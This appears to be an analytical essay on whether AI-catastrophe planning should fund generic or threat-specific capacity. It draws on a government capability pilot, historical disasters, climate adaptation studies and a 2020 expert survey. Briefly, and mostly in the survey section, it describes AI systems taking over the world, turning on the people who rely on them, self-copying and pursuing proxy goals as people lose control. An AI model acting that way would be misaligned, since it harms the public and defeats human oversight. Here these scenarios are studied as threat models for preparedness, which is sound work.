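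The results for loss of control are a bigger problem for spreading money thinly. Some of these scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. If a government had all 12 and each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the full response would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). A government that paid for only half of them might get almost no protection. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, so a government could usefully fill those gaps one at a time. Diminishing returns, which normally favour splitting a budget, may not apply to loss of control until a government has nearly all the capabilities it needs.

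Governments would also find some threats harder to improvise against. In the pilot, the estimated gap between the capabilities a crisis would require and those a government could field without preparation was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The biological and cyber gaps are smaller because existing institutions can handle part of the response. This supports preparing early for loss of control and concentration of power even if they are no more probable, since a government can leave more of the biological and cyber response until it is needed.

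Nine of the 13 capabilities were already useful in scenarios that were globally catastrophic but did not threaten human survival. The other four were useful only in the very worst cases, and all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A planner who already funds general crisis response can therefore see fairly clearly what extra protection against extinction would involve.

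Needs varied about as much within a class of scenarios as between classes. A government that decides to "prepare for cyberattacks" may still need to know whether it is preparing for a deliberate attack or an accident caused by an autonomous system. The researchers take this as a reason to choose scenarios systematically instead of relying on class labels.

The paper describes the pilot's ratings as "arguably underpowered" and treats the ranking as tentative. The raters often had to guess, because no state has ever done many of the things they were rating. Rating all 65 capabilities properly would take thousands of expert judgements, and language models could share the work only after being checked against experts. The method ranks the capabilities by priority but doesn't determine how much money to spend on each or when. It also assumes a generally competent government, so each country would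 need a separate audit of what it can do.

Their first recommendations are that governments decide in advance which institution leads in each class of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators. These are good ideas even if the ranking turns out to be wrong, because they would take very little money from anything else.

### Whether the probabilities are only hidden

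Bayesians, who hold that people should express all uncertainty as probabilities, object to these methods. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* argued that someone who knows nothing about n possibilities can give each a probability of 1/n and calculate expected values as usual. On this view, planners who refuse to state probabilities still use them implicitly, which makes them harder to see.

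The objection is strong against the pilot's scoring. The scoring is based on the share of scenarios in which a capability helps, so it gives every scenario the same weight, as if each were equally likely. Adding five more cyber scenarios would raise the priority of whatever helps against cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues admit that the make-up of their library implicitly weights the scenarios, but reply that explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem the method is meant to avoid.

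In *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of scenarios matters in a standard lake management problem. The choice strongly affected how robust each option looked, but had relatively little effect on how the options ranked. This is weak evidence about AI because it comes from a single lake problem. Another study of water planning, *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, warns that a minority of unfavourable scenarios can strongly influence the results.

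Assigning equal probabilities has its own problem, because the result depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. If the three futures in the payoff table each get one-third, generic averts 25 points on average and A-only averts 20. Now suppose the planner splits threat A into attacks by novices and attacks by experts, and gives each of the four futures one-quarter. Threat A then has a probability of one-half, A-only averts 30 points on average, and the planner switches from generic to A-only without any new evidence about the world.

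The worst-case and regret rules don't have this problem. Dividing threat A in two changes neither the worst payoff nor the largest regret, so these rules don't implicitly assign equal probabilities. But any listed future can determine the choice, however unlikely it is. One forum commenter called minimising regret "fanatically worst case-focused", and noted that leaving out the least plausible futures would help but would also be arbitrary. A planner who uses these rules must still decide which futures are plausible enough to list, which is a crude judgement of probability.

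A better defence is that the evidence may not support any single number. The same commenter replied that equal probabilities make sense when the evidence is symmetrical, but that it is usually lopsided and hard to weigh. Slightly different but equally defensible numbers can then reverse the decision, so the commenter would rather give a range. The economist Gilboa (2014) likewise argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that being rational does not require being a Bayesian.

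Planners who use ranges of probabilities face a subtler version of the objection if they prefer a strategy that does acceptably on most of the estimates they consider reasonable. To decide what counts as "most", they have to weight the estimates, and the weighted estimates average out to a single probability. A planner who gives equal weight to a 20% chance and a 60% chance is in effect using 40%.

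Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that the weights would be probabilities only if one of the estimates were correct and the planner didn't know which. If the evidence supports no single estimate, the weights only measure how much of the range favours each strategy. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM researchers often write of "unknown" probabilities, as though a correct one existed. They also think the reply fails for rules that count futures, the kind used in the AI pilot, because exactly one future will happen.

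Planners can sometimes avoid the dispute by asking what they would have to believe to change their minds, which is how Lempert and colleagues recommend comparing options. In the original payoff table, A-only beats generic if the probability of threat A is above about 42%. A planner who can say only that the probability is between 10% and 30% can still choose generic over A-only. If her range is 20% to 60%, she needs a better estimate or a rule that works without one.

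## Disasters that planners failed to anticipate

A planner who doesn't assign probabilities still has to decide which futures to list, and no decision rule can show how much danger the list leaves out. Past disasters give some evidence of this. A disaster can catch a government unprepared because nobody imagined it, because somebody did but officials ranked it too low to act on, or because officials expected it but never built the capacity to cope. Only the first case directly supports generic planning. In the other two, officials could have ranked the threat higher or built the capacity.

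### Pearl Harbor

On 27 November 1941, ten days before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, the US Navy Department sent a "war warning". The department expected an aggressive move within days against the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo, according to the text in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University. American planners were right that war was imminent and that Japan would strike in Southeast Asia, but they did not anticipate the attack on their own fleet.

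Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American government had intercepted messages that pointed to Japanese interest in Hawaii as a target, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The chapter quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied why the government had missed such signals. She argued that before an attack, a signal is obscure and could mean several things. It becomes clear only once people know which disaster to connect it with.

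In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling warned that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" and then stop thinking about whatever they have called improbable. He granted that the attack on Pearl Harbor was a long shot for Japan, but argued that war with the United States was one too, and that once Japan had decided on war, the attack was hardly reckless.

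Schelling's argument is about conditional probability. Suppose officials had given war a 20% chance, and an attack on Hawaii a 25% chance if war came. The attack would have had a 5% chance overall, which is easy to dismiss. By late November, when officials were nearly certain of war, the figure should have risen to almost 25%. AI planners who dismiss a pathway because it needs an unlikely first step should reconsider it if that step happens.

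Before Pearl Harbor, a general alert at every Pacific base would have helped even if nobody had guessed the target. The warning did order a defensive deployment, but people did not use the general capacity they had. A historian quoted by the 9/11 Commission wrote that "alert measures bowed to routine". Schelling also thought Japan would have called off the attack if the fleet had not been there, which would mean that a force meant to deter Japan helped cause the attack. Elsewhere in the foreword, he called the failure a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a well-informed government.

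### The September 11 attacks

American aviation security in the 1990s concentrated on bombs. A commission under Vice President Al Gore consulted experts inside and outside government in 1996, and its report did not mention suicide hijackings. Military air defenders considered hijacked aircraft, but only ones arriving from overseas, which they would have time to intercept. On September 11, 2001, al Qaeda hijacked airliners inside the United States and flew them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

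The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Its account of imagination is more complicated than the famous phrase suggests, because it describes many people who had imagined something similar:

- In 1998, intelligence agencies received an uncorroborated report of a Libyan plot to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center.
- In the same year, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but had no procedure for getting the president's orders on what the pilots should do.
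- Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.
- In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration named suicide hijacking as one of a few principal scenarios. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

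The aviation analysts identified the right scenario but ranked it low because they misjudged what the attackers wanted. Building more generic capacity is not the obvious way to fix that kind of ranking error.

The 9/11 Commission preferred a method that American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, work out what signs the preparations would leave, look for them, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The commissioners found that analysts studying al Qaeda had regularly used this method only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If analysts had applied it to aircraft, the commissioners believed, they would soon have noticed that the plot required a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. They could then have watched for suspicious flight students. In July 2001 the FBI reported possible terrorist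 interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August it arrested a student pilot, Zacarias Moussaoui. CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it did not change the warnings they issued.

Unanticipated disasters are an argument for developing more threat models. A few analysts can study twenty pathways to disaster for less than it costs to protect against one, so AI planners could investigate widely even if they spend most of their money on a few defences.

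Some fairly broad measures would also have helped. Stronger cockpit doors and better passenger searches obstruct hijackers whatever their goal, and Gore's commission had already complained about lax screening. These measures cover many kinds of hijacking but would do nothing against a truck bomb. Better information-sharing helps against a wider range of attacks, and two of the hijackers entered the country after intelligence agencies had lost track of them. But the 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting those two would have prevented the attacks by itself, because al Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not get in.

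### Terrorism scenarios and Hurricane Katrina

After 2001 the US government concentrated on terrorism. The president's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 national planning scenarios to work out what emergency services should be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Homeland Security* (2005) that some local officials and experts doubted whether this mixture reflected the real risks. Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this bias in their AI pilot.

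The Department of Homeland Security had a reasonable defence. Officials told GAO that they were less concerned about natural disasters because they had long experience of them, actuarial data and known seasonal patterns. The council had left out common disasters, such as floods, if it thought responders already had well-tested plans for them.

The bias also distorted the list of capabilities less than one might expect. The department derived 36 capabilities from the scenarios, and GAO found that 30 were useful in every kind of emergency. Of the six specific to terrorism, five concerned prevention and one concerned protecting infrastructure. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on September 11 as five familiar routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. This is good evidence that capacity to respond can be generic even when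 planners derive it from a narrow set of threats. It is also evidence that prevention usually has to be specific to the threat. An AI safety planner can expect hospitals and emergency command centres to be useful in many kinds of catastrophe, but a method for stopping an AI system from copying itself is useful in few.

Funding was spread less evenly than the list. The department had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments in four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism, and many local responders wanted equipment they could also use in ordinary disasters. GAO released its findings on 11 August 2005, 18 days before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana.

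Hurricane Katrina's damage to New Orleans in 2005 was easy to foresee. Much of the city lies below sea level, and the Army Corps of Engineers had a written plan for draining it. In July 2004, more than 300 officials and volunteers took part in a planning exercise for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. The scenario predicted widespread flooding, 67,000 deaths, and hospital generators failing before patients could be evacuated, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina.

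The preparations were late and short of money. In August 2000, Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan, but it got no reply at the time and the money didn't come until 2004. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 was postponed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Planners eventually decided that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in position 50 hours before a storm arrived, but no level of government arranged them. The focus on terrorism contributed to the delays, since FEMA had moved staff to homeland security, but the delays began before the September 11 attacks.

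The House Select Committee on Hurricane Katrina reached a similar verdict in *A Failure of Initiative*. Forecasters had predicted the storm accurately for five days. Officials had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but did not order a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until 19 hours before. The committee thought officials seemed to be "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans", and it wanted capacity that could grow to meet any disaster.

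Katrina is therefore only limited evidence for investing in generic capacity. Much of the missing capacity was generic, since buses and drivers would be as useful after a chemical leak as after a hurricane. But planners knew they needed 600 buses because they had studied one specific storm. They could have used that detailed threat model to decide how much generic capacity to buy, but nobody bought it.

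### The wrong pandemic

An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues note. The government wrote its pandemic plan in 2011, and according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, two later health secretaries failed to update it. In 2020 the country instead faced Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus and killed an estimated 230,000 people in Britain.

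*Module 1 report*, by Hallett (2024), the judge leading the public inquiry, concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable" (The National, 2024). Officials had considered coronaviruses, but they used SARS as their model, which spread between countries in 2003 without becoming a pandemic. They expected a similar outbreak to kill no more than about 200 people in the UK. Hallett called this "a significant error" because it suggested that a new disease other than influenza would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. According to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, risk assessments repeatedly mentioned plans for a SARS-type outbreak. The government could not produce these plans, and Hallett was not satisfied that they had ever existed.

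So planners had considered influenza that spread easily and a new disease that did not, but they had not seriously prepared for a new disease that spread easily. Asking two yes-or-no questions (is it influenza, and does it spread easily?) would have revealed the gap, which supports choosing scenarios systematically, as the AI pilot did. But those questions would not have revealed another failure that Mengesha and colleagues blame, which was not anticipating that people without symptoms would pass on the virus.

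Broader capacity would probably have helped. Antiviral drugs for influenza do little against a coronavirus, while contact tracers and laboratories that can quickly develop and run a new test are useful against many infections. But the plan was mostly about coping with the disease's effects instead of preventing its spread, according to NHS Providers' (2024) summary of the findings. The broadest measure would have been to improve the population's health. Hallett found that high levels of existing illness had left the country more vulnerable, according to VaccineNation's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*. This would have been worthwhile, but public health already takes a large share of public spending, so extra money for pandemic planning would have made little difference to it.

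Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and test a new pandemic strategy in a national exercise at least every three years. Exercises do little unless somebody acts on the results. The UK held one, Exercise Cygnus, in 2016, but by 2019 work on its recommendations was two years behind schedule, and preparations for leaving the European Union then delayed it further.

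Like the September 11 attacks, the pandemic was a threat that people had identified but underrated. The inquiry recommends hedging within a class of threats, which is a split strategy with some generic capacity. This doesn't require planners to prepare for threats nobody has thought of.

### Altruists in 1500 and 1800

The case for preparing for threats no one has imagined looks stronger over a span of centuries. In a thought experiment quoted in the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions, Nick Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. He could not usefully design a telephone, so he would do better to teach, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and leave the details to later generations.

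The essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, physics, biology or computing. If he had bet on the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly have chosen the wrong one, but he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would matter.

The writer Gwern Branwen offers the most uncomfortable example for AI safety planners. He imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the destruction of humanity is the most important task, and so spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. The man has a defensible priority but a worthless threat model. He would have helped more by working, investing or making scientific discoveries, because economic and scientific growth eventually gave people vaccines and the wealth to pay for protection.

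These examples leave out targeted bets that would have succeeded. In 1798 the physician Edward Jenner published evidence that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected people against smallpox. An altruist in 1800 who spent everything on spreading vaccination would have made an excellent choice, because smallpox was already killing people and a defence existed.

Toby Ord's reply to the thought experiments depends on a similar difference, since we can already name the technologies that threaten humanity and someone in 1500 could not. Beckstead's argument also assumes that later people will be better placed to act. If an AI catastrophe could happen within ten years, most of the people who would have to prevent it are already working. Tomasik doubted only that we could choose a specific focus more than a few decades ahead.

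Ord's reply is a better reason to focus on AI than to focus on one AI threat model. In 1995, American intelligence agencies identified civil aviation, the White House and Wall Street as vulnerable to terrorists. The agencies had the right technology and some plausible targets, but aviation experts still defended against bombs. We may similarly be able to identify AI as the dangerous technology without knowing how it would cause a disaster.

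### Disasters that did not happen

We know about all four historical cases from investigations of failure. Investigators rarely study disasters that good planning prevented, so the historical record makes targeted planning look worse than it is. Suppose a government faces 110 threats and its planners list 100 of them. Targeted defences stop 90 of the listed threats, but the other 10 and the 10 unlisted threats all cause disasters. A historian would then find 20 disasters, half of them from unlisted threats, even though the planners missed only one threat in eleven.

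Some successes leave records. In late 1999 American and Jordanian authorities uncovered terrorist plots timed for the millennium. The 9/11 Commission writes that the United States then relaxed, and few people now remember those plots. Other successes are overlooked because they happened during larger failures. Hurricane Pam's draft plans had rescuers take people to the nearest dry ground, from which others would carry them to medical centres. Crews saved thousands of people this way during Katrina, although the method was only half successful according to *Hurricane Pam*. The Select Committee also credited accurate weather forecasts with preventing further deaths.

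The effort to fix the Year 2000 computer fault is the best-known example of planning whose success is disputed. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent huge sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics pointed out that countries that spent far less also had few failures, so much of the work may have been unnecessary. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on old computer systems and benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired. Both sides may be partly right. The fault was unusually well suited to targeted planning because planners knew its cause and exact date in advance.

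Hindsight creates the opposite bias. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports. With that many reports, investigators can find a warning of almost any attack and then call it foreseeable. If a threat counts as listed only when somebody had a budget and staff to deal with it, an air attack on Hawaii, suicide hijackings and an easily spread coronavirus come much closer to being unlisted. This gives generic planning some indirect support, because planners may think of the right pathway and still be unable to pick it out from the others.

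A fairer test would take a list that planners wrote in advance and check what happened next. The 15 American scenarios included a major hurricane, which came in 2005, an influenza pandemic, which came in 2009, and an attack with homemade bombs, which terrorists carried out in Boston in 2013. Covid-19 resembled the influenza scenario in some ways and not in others. Nobody has attacked the United States with a nuclear device, plague or nerve agent since planners wrote the list. Targeted prevention may have worked, or those threats may never have been very likely, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

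## Field studies of climate adaptation

People planning for rare disasters get few chances to test their lists of threats. Droughts and floods recur often enough that researchers who study climate adaptation can compare how people fared after preparing in different ways. They have long argued about a choice much like the one AI planners face, whether to build general strength or defences against a specific hazard.

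### Generic and specific capacity

Adaptive capacity is the ability of a household, community or country to prepare for, respond to and recover from climate harm. In *Building Adaptive Capacity to Climate Change in Less Developed Countries*, Lemos, Agrawal and colleagues divide it into generic and specific capacity. Generic capacity helps with many kinds of trouble and includes income, education, health and political voice. Specific capacity helps with a particular climate hazard, such as irrigation for drought or shelters for cyclones.

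Generic capacity often comes with wealth. But according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, a high average income is neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign that a country can adapt. In small island states, economic growth even removed some protection, because it brought a more individualistic culture and made extended families less willing to share one another's losses.

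Eakin, Lemos and Nelson (2014), in *Differentiating capacities as a means to sustainable climate change adaptation*, argue that governments must build both capacities together, because institutions that strengthen one can undermine the other. They drew on studies of farming in Arizona, north-east Brazil and southern Mexico, and proposed four main ways the two capacities interact, depending on whether each is strong or weak. Lemos and colleagues do not sort their cases this way, but four of the cases fit fairly well.

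Both capacities were weak among many Ethiopian herders when three rainy seasons in a row largely failed between 1998 and 2000. Selling animals to buy food would leave a family poorer when the next drought came. Many families ate less to keep their animals but still ended up with herds too small to grow again. This is a poverty trap, in which a household has too few assets to build up more. The government handled the crisis much better than the famine of the 1980s, but its emergency relief did not get these households out of the trap.

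Bangladesh comes closest to combining strong specific capacity with weak generic capacity. After a cyclone killed more than half a million people in 1970, the government and aid organisations built a network of shelters. During the 1998 flood, freer trade, food imports and relief prevented a famine like the one that had killed tens of thousands in 1974. But families borrowed heavily to eat, and relief came to at most a sixth of what they borrowed. Fifteen months later, poor households hit by the flood still had debts equal to about a month and a half of their consumption. Lemos and colleagues count this as coping, not adaptation, because these families would be weaker when the next flood came. A planner whose main aim is to prevent mass death could reasonably count it as a success for specific measures.

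Some large commercial farmers in northern Mexico had better access to land, credit and markets than neighbours who held land collectively, and the government guaranteed their insurance. When it withdrew that support in the 1990s, the large farmers turned out to be more vulnerable to bad weather because they had too few crops and other sources of income to fall back on. Their poorer neighbours had never been able to rely on the state and had learned to manage risk themselves. Lemos and colleagues warn of rigidity traps, in which outside support makes people complacent or stifles their own efforts. In some Andean villages, public water projects that nobody had asked for made residents less likely to deal with shortages together.

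In Brazil's Jaguaribe river basin, both capacities grew. A 1997 reform gave water users a say in how officials shared out the water, which made decisions more open and reduced conflict. During a severe drought in 2001, water agencies worked together to pay rice growers to give up their share, which saved fruit orchards that would have taken years to replace. The benefits were uneven, since small farmers and rural workers still had little influence and less access to climate information.

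If the two capacities depend on each other, the earlier expected-value models are too simple, because they add up the payoffs of different kinds of work. The IPCC cites research suggesting that an economy is only as safe as its weakest resource or capacity allows. In the extreme case, protection equals the smaller of the two capacities. Ten units of money split evenly would then buy five units of protection, while a nine-to-one split would buy only one. A planner would have a strong reason to fund both capacities, even without diminishing returns and even if she were certain which hazard was coming.

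### Drought in north-east Brazil

Lemos, Lo and colleagues (2016) looked for this relationship among poor farming households in north-east Brazil, most of which depend on rain. Households with higher incomes, especially incomes that did not depend on the weather, were more likely to have irrigation, so generic capacity (income) went together with specific capacity (irrigation). But Bolsa Família, a programme that pays poor families if their children attend school and get vaccinated, had not raised incomes enough to protect recipients from hunger during droughts.

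*The limits of poverty reduction in support of climate change adaptation* (Nelson et al., 2016), by four of the same five researchers, compares interviews with 484 farming households in the state of Ceará after the 1998 drought and 480 after the 2012 drought. Both times, the interviewers worked in the same six municipalities and drew names at random from rural workers' union rolls. The researchers counted a household as food insecure if the drought had made it eat less, eat worse or rely on assistance for food. They then tested 21 possible predictors of food insecurity, 13 generic and eight specific.

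Between the two droughts, average income per person more than doubled after inflation, and the share of adults with a high school education rose from 4% to 15%. Food insecurity nevertheless rose from 22% of households to 35%. Wealth still protected people, even though the overall rise looks like a serious failure of generic capacity. In the statistical model, households that owned more durable goods and farm equipment were much less likely to be food insecure. Households that received more of their income from pensions also did better, while education made no detectable difference.

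Irrigation had the clearest benefit of the specific measures. In 2012 an irrigated household had about half the odds of food insecurity of a similar household without irrigation. Spare land was also associated with lower risk, because a farmer could choose where to plant. There was weaker evidence that manioc, a drought-tolerant crop, helped too. But households had invested little of their new income in these measures. The share with irrigation rose only from 17% to 24% in 14 years. The share growing manioc rose from 15% to 43%, but the first figure was unusually low because cuttings had been unavailable.

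The comparison between the two years is weaker than the comparison between households, because the second drought was much worse. On the rainfall index that Nelson and colleagues report, where zero is normal, three of the six municipalities were above zero from February to April 1998, while five were below −1.5 in the same months of 2012. For a household without irrigation and with the same assets and land in both years, the estimated odds of food insecurity were about five times as high in 2012 as in 1998. The raw odds for the whole sample only about doubled, probably in part because households had gained wealth in the meantime that protected them.

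The government had also phased out the food handouts and temporary paid work it had provided in earlier droughts, which politicians often used to buy loyalty. It did so as Bolsa Família and other anti-poverty measures grew, and policymakers seem to have assumed that better-off families could manage drought for themselves. The government did offer insurance, and 38% of the sampled households had enrolled, but none had received a payment by the time of the interviews. The rise in food insecurity may therefore be stronger evidence that withdrawing specific help too early is dangerous than that generic capacity is weak.

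Nobody assigned irrigation or income at random, so the study can't show how much either one reduced hunger. A farmer with irrigation may also have better soil or more skill, and a family that already eats well can more easily afford a pump. The two municipalities with the most irrigation also had a river or springs and better public services. The researchers adjusted for municipality, but that doesn't remove differences between farms within a municipality. They also interviewed separate samples in the two years, so they could not follow a family as it became richer.

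The published model also does not test whether assets and irrigation make each other more useful, so the claim that the two capacities strengthen each other depends more on case studies than on these statistics. A trial that offered some villages cash, some pumps, some both and some neither would be a much better test.

### Later evidence

Herwehe and Scott (2017), in *Drought adaptation and development*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same region. They examined farmers with irrigated land in the state of Pernambuco during the drought of 2011–2013, the worst in half a century. They concluded that economic growth, social programmes and new technology had led to widespread and successful adaptation, most of it unintended. The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile, because the Pernambuco farmers already had irrigation, a specific defence that general prosperity could build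 on and that most households in Ceará lacked.

In *What Shapes Vulnerability and Risk Management in Semi-Arid India*, Singh, Solomon and colleagues (2019) applied the distinction between the two capacities to three dry regions. They found that good development did not always lead to effective adaptation, and that people needed specific capacities to benefit fully from it.

*Generic and specific facets of vulnerability for analysing trade‐offs and synergies* (Thiault, 2019) tested the distinction between generic and specific capacity outside climate, using surveys of 446 members and leaders of 42 fishing unions in Chile that faced poaching and unstable prices. Generic capacity probably helped the unions build specific capacity against both threats, and preparing for one did not weaken preparation for the other. This is mildly encouraging for a split strategy. However, unions with more capacity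 were no less exposed to either threat, perhaps because something prevented them from using it.

Harley and Clark (2025), in *Building Capacity to Adapt Development Pathways to Protect Human Well-being*, cite a 2021 review that searched more than 48,000 publications on adaptation and found little evidence that risk had fallen across whole systems. Some projects increased vulnerability or moved it elsewhere, as when a levee protects one town but worsens flooding downstream. Harley and Clark still regard "richer is safer" as one of the field's general findings. Wealth seems to help on average, even though many projects meant to build adaptive capacity have achieved little.

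### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Bernardi and colleagues, whose framework for societal adaptation to AI was described earlier, compare controls on AI capabilities to cutting carbon emissions, and societal adaptation to reducing the harm from whatever warming still occurs. They cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The comparison is useful for deciding where to act in a causal chain, but not for deciding whether adaptation should be generic or specific, because climate adaptation includes both generic measures, such as schools, and specific ones, such as irrigation pumps.

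"Generic" also means something much broader in climate research than in AI safety, as "broad" did in Beckstead's dissertation. The Brazilian results are therefore more direct evidence about general spending on health or education than about generic AI safety work. But they suggest one way generic AI work could fail. A government might give an AI testing office plenty of staff and legal authority, yet the office might have no test for the capability that turns out to matter, just as many families in Ceará had general means but lacked the particular tool they needed.

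The policy change in Ceará is a more practical warning. A government that sets up a general AI emergency agency may be tempted to cut DNA screening or software repair because it expects the agency to cope with any emergency. This could make the agency's net benefit small or even negative. A funder considering such an agency should ask what officials would stop doing once it existed.

The comparison with AI risks is weakest on whether the harm recurs. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Britain reduced pedestrian accidents and smoking as people adapted to the dangers. Both dangers harmed people every year, so officials could try a speed limit or a campaign and see whether it worked. Farmers in Ceará likewise know what a drought looks like and which crops survive it. Nelson and colleagues note that researchers can measure adaptive capacity properly only when a real hazard forces people to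 use it. An AI catastrophe may leave no chance to try again, and Harley and Clark warn that trial and error has limits wherever change is irreversible. Criminal cyberattacks are more like droughts than a loss of control would be, because they recur and individual hospitals can learn from them.

Most climate disasters leave some places unharmed that can send help. Harley and Clark argue that societies adapt more easily when shocks and assets are unevenly spread, and that this advantage shrinks when tightly connected systems fail together. If most hospitals in a country depended on the same AI model, one fault could affect them all and leave none with spare staff to lend. They suggest "circuit breakers" that stop a shock from spreading. For AI, these might include limits on how many essential services depend on one system.

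A human attacker or a hostile AI system could also look for the weakest defence, whereas drought affects farms whether or not they have irrigation. A measure that protects 90% of hospitals would prevent most of the harm from a random fault, but perhaps much less from an opponent who could find the other 10%. Field studies of weather are therefore likely to overstate how well partial protection would work against such an opponent.

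For a named AI threat, the climate evidence reasonably supports funding general capacity and specific defences together. If harm came by a pathway that planners had not listed, people would have to create the specific defence after it began, and the Brazilian cases suggest that the time this takes can vary widely. The Jaguaribe agencies worked out a payment scheme during a single drought. In Ceará, where each household had to find its own money and water, the share with irrigation rose by seven percentage points in 14 years.

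## Expert surveys and the record of AI forecasts

Farmers in Ceará knew from the record of past droughts that their next disaster would probably be another one. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so planners who want to concentrate on one threat model have to rely on somebody's judgement about which pathway is most likely. Surveys show whether experts agree about this, and the record of past AI forecasts gives some idea of how much to trust their judgement.

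### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The five scenarios were:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world.
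- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later turn on the people who rely on them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, while people gradually lose control over what they actually care about.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, for example to build a weapon or entrench a dictatorship.

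Respondents as a group favoured no single scenario, giving each a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, and 20% to "other". Individual respondents held much stronger views. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents put three or more scenarios at 10% or less. Answers differed from the average by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different answer. Respondents reported low confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

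According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, survey respondents were slightly more worried about the dangers of their own field. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about failures of the AI. The difference was roughly 15% versus 10%. Researchers may choose a field because of what they fear, or come to fear what they study. In either case, a funder could change how a survey ranks the risks by inviting different people to take it.

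The 20% for "other" is the nearest thing to an expert estimate for unlisted pathways, but it is too high because some respondents used it for scenarios they could describe, a few of which had already appeared in print. However, apart from the first, almost all the named scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the first since entering the field. A funder asking the same question in 2015 would probably have had a much shorter list to choose from.

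Clarke and colleagues admit that their scenarios overlapped, so one catastrophe could fit more than one scenario, and that their definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was confusing. It included disasters that better use of AI would have prevented, such as a commenter's example of a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI could have stopped if one had existed. The researchers had meant to include such cases but could not tell whether respondents had understood this. They described the results as only "signposts", and they had not asked which interventions would help.

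### Trusting the group or trusting yourself

A funder who trusts the group as a whole could use its average answers, which were 15–18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". These are all far below the 42% at which A-only overtook generic capacity in the earlier payoff table, so with those payoffs the funder should prefer generic capacity.

This conclusion depends on how finely the survey divides the danger. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%, so a defence that worked against all three would exceed the 42% threshold. The same answers can therefore support targeting misalignment as a class while hedging among specific versions of it. But it is far from clear that one defence could cover all three. Tests for hidden goals might catch the first two kinds of system but do little about one that openly pursues the crime statistics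 it was told to improve.

A researcher who gives one scenario 70% is well above the break-even point, so by her own estimate she should concentrate on it. But nobody can give 70% to two scenarios, so at least five respondents had each put most of their probability on a different one. She needs a reason to think her judgement is better than that of four equally confident colleagues. Their disagreement does give the field some of the hedging that individual researchers can't do alone.

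### Newer surveys

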